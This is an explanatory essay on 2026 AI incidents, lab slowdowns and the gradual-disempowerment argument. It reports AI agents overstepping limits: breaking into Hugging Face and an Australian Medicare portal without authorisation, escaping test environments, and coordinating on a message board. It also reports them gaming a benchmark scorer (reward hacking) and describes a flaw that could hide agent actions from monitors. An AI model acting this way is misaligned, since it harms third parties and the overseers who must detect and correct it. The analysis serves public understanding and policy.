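Sellers set the aim of earning more, and their software chose or recommended prices to meet it. RealPage's software allegedly did so with the help of rivals' confidential data. Customers could only choose among the prices they were offered. Any seller could have overridden a price in time, but had no reason to, because no single price looked wrong and cutting it would have cost money. The result suited sellers better than buyers. Lawsuits have won some money back for renters and led to changes in the software involved, but courts have much less power over programs that reach the same prices on their own.

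## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026, and who answered for it

While taking tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and an Australian government website, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI took nine days to connect one break-in to its own agents and about eight weeks to notice the other. People can't stop an act they don't know about, so their control depended on how soon they found out and what precautions they had already taken.

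### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they went beyond the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, took a limited amount of private data by breaking into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

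Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, the day after an alert about unusual activity on its network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, which they coordinated on an improvised message board. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI explains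 that some of them had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent had found the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

### What people had chosen and what nobody had

People at OpenAI chose the test, the goal, the number of agents and the safeguards. They left off many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products because they wanted to see what the models could do. They also had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which they used on many training runs but not on this test.

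Some of the tasks may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that one of the main model's training runs had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July.

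No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to divide the work among themselves. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. One stopped because it had similar doubts, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. No one could have predicted from OpenAI's instructions alone which agents would join in.

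### The Medicare portal

The Australian break-in had happened about three weeks earlier, during an internal test in which OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States). It opened non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

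OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

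The table counts the days from the start of each break-in.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | 55 days |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | by day 10 | 84 days |
| The public learned of OpenAI's part | 10 days | 97 days |

Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare break-in for almost eight weeks. The agent had finished its work, the company had not looked at the records, and the agency had not noticed the intruder. When people hack deliberately, as the operators of GTG-1002 did, at least the hackers know about it. Hugging Face, by contrast with the Medicare agency, detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was behind it.

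### The case that these were ordinary failures

Many of OpenAI's mistakes before the Hugging Face attack are common in industrial accidents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew of and wiped the message board in the process, but the leaders of the response did not know what the board had been for. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

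OpenAI also has evidence that better precautions would have worked. It calculates that its monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. If these findings are right, OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack but had not applied it.

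Both results come from OpenAI, which knew by then what to look for. The claim about monitoring applies to the software it was running in August, and the July version might have done worse. A hundredfold reduction in each agent's risk also reduces the overall risk of an attack by less than that, because small individual risks add up, as they do with the people able to cause a biological catastrophe. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of starting an attack, at least one attack would be practically certain, and cutting each agent's chance to 0.01 per cent would still leave a probability of about 11 per cent. Copies of the same model don't behave independently, but a company that runs this many agents has to plan for rare behaviour.

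### The case that delegation creates acts nobody chose

The details support OpenAI's description of what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The attack didn't serve anyone's aim. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability accurately, and the cheating prevented that. The agents were acting on a false belief about the scorer. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. The hesitant agent was following an instruction no person had written when it went back to work after reading "GO".

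This account also suits OpenAI, because it draws attention to the agents and away from the people who set up the test. But AI researchers have known for at least a decade that systems trained to earn a reward may find unintended ways to get it, called *reward hacking*. In OpenAI's own example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race instead circled to collect the same points repeatedly. So although the company could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, it could have expected some agents to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve.

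The public knows much less about the Medicare agent's reasoning. No group seems to have led it to misbehave, so the case suggests that a single agent with an ordinary research task can overstep its limits when it is refused. The agent needed the internet to do its task, so cutting off access would have made the task impossible. The safeguards that would have helped are a model that accepts a refusal, or monitoring that interrupts a model that keeps trying.

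People at OpenAI made choices that affected how likely a break-in was and how long it would go unnoticed, though nobody chose either break-in. The evidence for this is strongest in the Hugging Face case, and most of it comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators could examine, and those dates left out the warnings in May and the days after 13 July when the attack had still not been traced. METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

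### Liability for an act nobody intended

Serious crimes usually require that a person intended the act, or knew of the risk and ignored it. That is hard to show when an agent opens a file without anyone's knowledge. In September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it technically hadn't broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

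The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, though it has not released the full report. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such an offence, prosecutors could point to a safeguard that the company had but did not switch on, without having to prove that anyone wanted the break-in.

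Such an offence fits these cases well, because it holds a company responsible for the choices it did make. Much would depend on what courts consider reasonable. If no AI company monitored its internal tests, a defendant could argue that it had followed industry practice. That defence would be weaker now that OpenAI has published evidence that monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

The review also recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies currently choose whether to report incidents. OpenAI faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, and that month it and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government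 plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require reporting and create an AI safety regulator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date.

A reporting deadline alone would not have helped much in June. If OpenAI had had to notify the government within three days of discovering the break-in, Services Australia would have heard after 58 days instead of 84, because the first 55 passed before OpenAI knew. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its own records, and a company might search less thoroughly if discovery started a deadline and could lead to a heavy fine. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, which would reduce that problem. A duty to monitor agents while they work would address the longer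 part of the delay, before discovery, and could let someone stop an agent before it did harm.

### The four questions

OpenAI told the agents to pass a hacking test and to research medical spending, but nobody told them to break into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. OpenAI also chose their tools and safeguards, but the agents found options it had not meant to give them. People at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if they had understood the warnings, or interrupted it if they had monitored the test. Nobody stopped the Medicare agent, because nobody knew what it was doing. The affected organisations found both results unacceptable, although Albanese called the direct consequences in Australia minor. The organisations could repair their systems but could not undo the agents' access to private files.

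## What happened when AI companies said they should slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents both broke out of tests in 2026, use AI to build the next generation of AI. If their leaders decide to go faster, their own products help them do it. That year, many of those leaders said the pace had become too fast, and some paused part of their work. Their later actions are a fairly direct test of whether the people who build a technology can also choose its speed.

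### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side presses on although all would gain by holding back. The two kettle shops faced the same problem when they could choose only once, but their competition gave customers cheaper kettles. AI companies compete partly by building more capable systems sooner. If that leaves them less time to make the systems safe, people outside the companies bear much of the risk.

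Suppose company A will build a system with some dangerous ability in 12 months, and company B in 13. If only A pauses for six months, B still finishes in month 13, so the world has one extra month to prepare and A finishes five months after B. If both pause for six months, the world has six extra months and A keeps its lead. A pause by the leader alone delays the first such system by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter, while a pause by the follower alone doesn't delay it.

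The example assumes that B works at the same speed whatever A does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), admits that being ahead speeds up the field, so a leader that slowed down might slow its rivals a little too. But he wants Anthropic to stay near the front because he thinks other companies then copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi replies that Anthropic also draws others into racing towards *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and that even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

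An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways for companies to stop together when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could give in to public pressure, agree among themselves, let a single auditor test everyone's models, or obey a law requiring them to stop. The proposal warns that a pause by agreement might violate antitrust law. AI companies that wanted to slow down together for the public's benefit might therefore need government help.

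### From the February policy to the September accord

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The example of companies A and B explains this condition, since a company with no lead gains no time for anyone by pausing alone. But the condition also lets Anthropic continue when its rivals are closest, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners.

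In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, did not think the call was genuine. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. Since a warning can be good for business and still be true, Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence of whether the call was genuine than its timing.

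On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability.

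So the signatories wanted the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. In August it gave details of a two-week pause, which Kahn (2026) mentions in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. The pause covered *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results, on models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had experienced similar but less severe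 incidents, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he thought "even an extra year or two" of research could greatly reduce the risk.

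Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which was the only one of these steps it could take alone.

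Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That might prevent some misuse, but companies could still use their strongest models internally to build stronger ones, which was the first of Amodei's two worries.

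President Donald Trump disagreed with all of them, replying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes this reply and also China's Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

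Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example is evidence that a company can wait when it sees a reason to, but weaker evidence that companies will wait long enough when a rival is about to overtake them.

Five days later an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised for. Withholding an almost finished product means giving up sales, so this was more costly than signing a letter.

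On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it favours steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Back to training, and the proposals of November

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that during the pause it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and that they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It says it then repaired the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier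 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The pause therefore did some good. But OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were sufficient, and the public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they said they had not verified this.

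On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which outlines a law for the leading AI companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its main provisions. Companies would assess the risks of each new leading model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training or release. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

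Anthropic also announced steps of its own, which Amodei describes as experiments, not permanent commitments. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October. Zvi welcomes this but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

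| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of main training for its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Using each new leading model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

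In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that, once AI takes over its own improvement, six more generations of Claude might remain before it reaches the level he worries about. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add roughly 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two Amodei said he wanted.

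Even these totals are probably too high, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A company could also train each model for longer before declaring it finished, so it would have to wait less often.

OpenAI published a rival plan on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argue that people could lose control of an AI they no longer understand, even if it shares their values. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

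OpenAI proposes measuring capability with *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 10 equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The article also reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

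Both plans are based on the argument that a company can't slow down much by itself. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors and that, without common standards, a company that slows down can't know whether the others are slowing too. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants legislators to set the rules, while OpenAI would start with an agreement between companies.

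### How much of the work AI does

Slowing down becomes harder to organise if AI does more of the research, because fewer people can then notice a problem and stop. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, so a systematic error in those ratings would distort the figure.

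The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that AI models write 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. This more familiar figure makes automation look further along, but code is only part of research, as Kwa pointed out. A person may still choose the questions and interpret the results when AI writes the code.

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. Handing 26 per cent of the work to AI might not be enough for that. If AI took over that share completely and didn't affect the rest, the same staff could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as much. They would need to hand over half the work to double their output. The finding is easier to believe because a company that wanted to advertise its AI, or to frighten people about it, would have preferred a more dramatic one. It is slightly at odds with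 Amodei's "drastically faster", although the pace can rise a good deal without doubling. And if the share went from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, it could plausibly pass 50 per cent before a legislature finished debating a bill.

### While a law takes two years

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Lord of the Rings character who takes a whole day to say hello. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog describes the practical causes of delay in the United States. Several committees in each chamber would claim jurisdiction over a bill on the pace of AI. The Senate would need 60 votes to end debate, and the two chambers would then have to reconcile their texts. Regulators who used existing powers could face lawsuits, and a single district judge could suspend their rule during the case.

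Suppose that a law takes 24 months. A capability that doubles every 7 months grows in that time by a factor of

2^(24/7) ≈ 11,

and one that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of

2^(24/4) = 64.

METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated a doubling time of roughly 4 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. If AI can complete a task of one working day when a legislator introduces the bill, then by the time the law takes effect it could complete one of about 11 working days at the slower rate, or 64 working days (about three months) at the faster rate.

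A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on who uses it, what safeguards it has and how well others can defend themselves. Harm may barely increase for a year and then jump when a model can carry out a particular attack from start to finish. The trend may also slow. But legislators should expect their rules to apply to models quite different from today's.

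By the same calculation, a short pause achieves little. With a doubling time of 4 months, delaying the whole trend by 11 days would make the longest tasks AI can handle about 6 per cent shorter on any later date. A six-week delay would make them about 21 per cent shorter. A pause by one company would have less effect, since the others would keep working. By contrast, if an agreement stretched the doubling time from 4 months to 8, the length of these tasks would grow 8-fold over 24 months instead of 64-fold.

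Whether Congress will pass any such law is uncertain. Punto Informatico thinks the chances may be better in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto such a bill. Some legislators want to go much further than Amodei. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar promotes a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

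### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. In late September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

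By November, the US and China had begun their AI dialogue, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

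These measures could reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, and a warning channel might have been useful in a year when agents broke into foreign systems. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it".

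Opinion inside the industry kept moving the other way. VOA also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had seen no need for a common slowdown.

### Whether the pauses prove control

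A defender of the amplification thesis can point out that every pause worked. When people at OpenAI and Anthropic decided to stop some training, it stopped. They used the time for repairs, kept back a model that had failed its tests, and resumed when they chose to, without a government forcing them or a machine preventing them. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators also suggests that companies can compete on caution. Caution may not cost them much either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its delay and waiting period, although one morning's share price is weak evidence.

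A sceptic would point out that the same pauses were short and limited. The longest minimum set for any pause was six weeks, while Amodei wanted a year or two. OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents, so they show that it can react to a failure, which is easier than slowing down before one happens. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again, and no outside body could extend a pause.

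This doesn't show that the companies can't stop for longer, because nobody has tried. Anthropic keeps going partly by Amodei's choice. He doesn't want to halt AI development, because he values its benefits and believes that Anthropic can build it safely. He says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident or how he would find out that he was wrong. Talk of an unstoppable race can also serve as an excuse, as Winner warned about runaway technology in general, and it is convenient for people getting rich from the race.

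The best evidence that competition limits the companies' choices is that Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone than Anthropic observes alone. He thinks a law should impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The comparison is imperfect, since he calls the 14 days a first small step and the legal wait would apply only after a large jump in capability. But it fits the February policy, which made a pause depend on Anthropic's lead, and OpenAI's complaint about the disadvantages of stopping. Each company has a good deal of control over its own training, but together they have very little control over the speed of the field, as their leaders acknowledge when they ask for common rules.

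### The four questions

Company leaders set out to build more capable AI, and by the autumn several also wanted more time to make it safe. Their rivals' progress limited their options, because a company that slowed down alone risked losing its position without gaining the world much time. Companies could withdraw their own models and stop their own training, which they did for days or weeks, but their competitors still knew how to build models and nobody was able to stop the whole industry. More than 1,200 employees, worried about the overall pace, asked for a way to control it, while Trump saw far more to gain than to lose.

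## The argument that humans lose influence gradually, and its critics

AI companies compete mainly with one another, and their leaders know they are in a race. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that similar pressure could act on every employer, government and publisher that can use AI in place of people. In their scenario, each organisation has good reasons to rely on people a little less. Together, these decisions cause people to permanently lose influence over their economies, states and culture, even though no AI seizes power.

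*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans might stay numerous and prosperous after losing their influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition matters because people often lose influence and later recover some of it, as renters did when they sued RealPage. It also makes the danger hard to confirm, since a temporary loss looks the same as the start of a permanent one.

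### Why societies serve people at all

The argument rests on five premises.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve most people tolerably well at present.
2. They do so largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
3. AI will come to do most of what they need people for, more cheaply or to a higher standard.
4. Organisations that keep people in these roles anyway will lose ground to organisations that don't.
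5. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely.

Evidence could show any of the five claims to be false, though the third is a forecast and the first depends partly on what someone means by serving people well. The conclusion that the outcome would be bad also requires a value judgement. Someone who cares only about comfort might not mind a society that ignored her wishes, as long as it fed and housed her.

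The argument depends most on its second premise. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that human civilisation serves humans, to the extent that it does, mostly because they are useful. His co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that democracy spread through competition more than moral progress, because states whose people had schooling and a say in politics fought better and produced more.

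Countries that live off natural resources offer a rough test of this argument, because their rulers need most people less. In the comments on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader suggests that a government that needs skilled workers will pay for schools and roads, while one with gold near its ports has no need to. Qatar's rulers use gas revenue to provide generous public services but give citizens little say in national politics, which resembles the comfortable powerlessness the argument predicts. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. So institutions that people build while they are needed may last after the need declines. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when the need disappears.

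Another reader asks why modern economies support so many people who don't work, such as pensioners and disabled people, who receive a great deal from the state and give it little in return. Others reply that workers care about relatives who can't work, and that societies have at times murdered or sterilised people they considered useless. Both replies seem right. They suggest that people without economic value depend on the goodwill of those who have it, and hardly anyone would have it if AI did nearly all the work. But pensioners also vote, and their votes would still count legally if AI took over people's jobs.

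### How competition and feedback would work

The fourth premise can hold even if cautious organisations keep growing. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make most of its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the second company is 2.7 times its original size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from 50 to 28 per cent. After 40 years it is seven times its original size and its share is 13 per cent. People would by then be making a small part of the decisions in that market, even though the company that kept them in charge had grown every year.

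The growth rates are invented, and real ones could favour the company run by people if AI made expensive mistakes. The shares would also stop moving if the difference in growth rates disappeared, for example because customers came to prefer the company run by people or a law made both companies keep people in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to spread between the economy, the state and culture. If AI replaces workers, a government collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that own the AI, so it has more reason to listen to those companies. AI can also help the government administer and police the country with fewer officials who might object. People also read and watch more AI-made material, and some of it may persuade them that handing over more decisions is sensible. Voters who believe this will not ask their government to protect human jobs.

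In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, singles out the cultural part of the argument as a great point. Until now, a society whose beliefs stopped its people from working or staying alive would have ruined itself, which limited how harmful a widespread belief could become. If AI does the work, a society can keep functioning even when its people hold beliefs that are very bad for them.

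### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Much AI safety research aims at *alignment*, which usually means getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends. Alignment would help with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since nobody intended the break-in, but it would not stop the company in the example from growing faster than its cautious rival, because that company's AI already does what its managers want.

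Kulveit adds that companies and governments will build the most capable systems, which will serve whoever built them. He thinks people who expect aligned AI to solve the problem imagine an AI that they run at home and that represents them faithfully. For example, the software that sets rents serves the landlord, and making it more obedient doesn't help the tenant. Sharma and colleagues think people could start to lose influence before AI replaces anyone, if those who let AI distort their judgements get more done than those who don't.

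The difficulty is clearest in government. If official AI systems obey the president personally, they give one person far more power than a constitution allows. If they serve the state as an institution, the politicians formally in charge may do little more than sign what the systems prepare. A legislature could design systems that answer separately to courts and elected bodies, but that is a problem of constitutional law, and training a model to follow instructions doesn't solve it.

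### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure the gradual loss of influence that some people worry about. The measure is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Moon and Boudreaux work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

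Moon and Boudreaux's central idea is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would lose that power as soon as any member left. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can win. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

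| AI members | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
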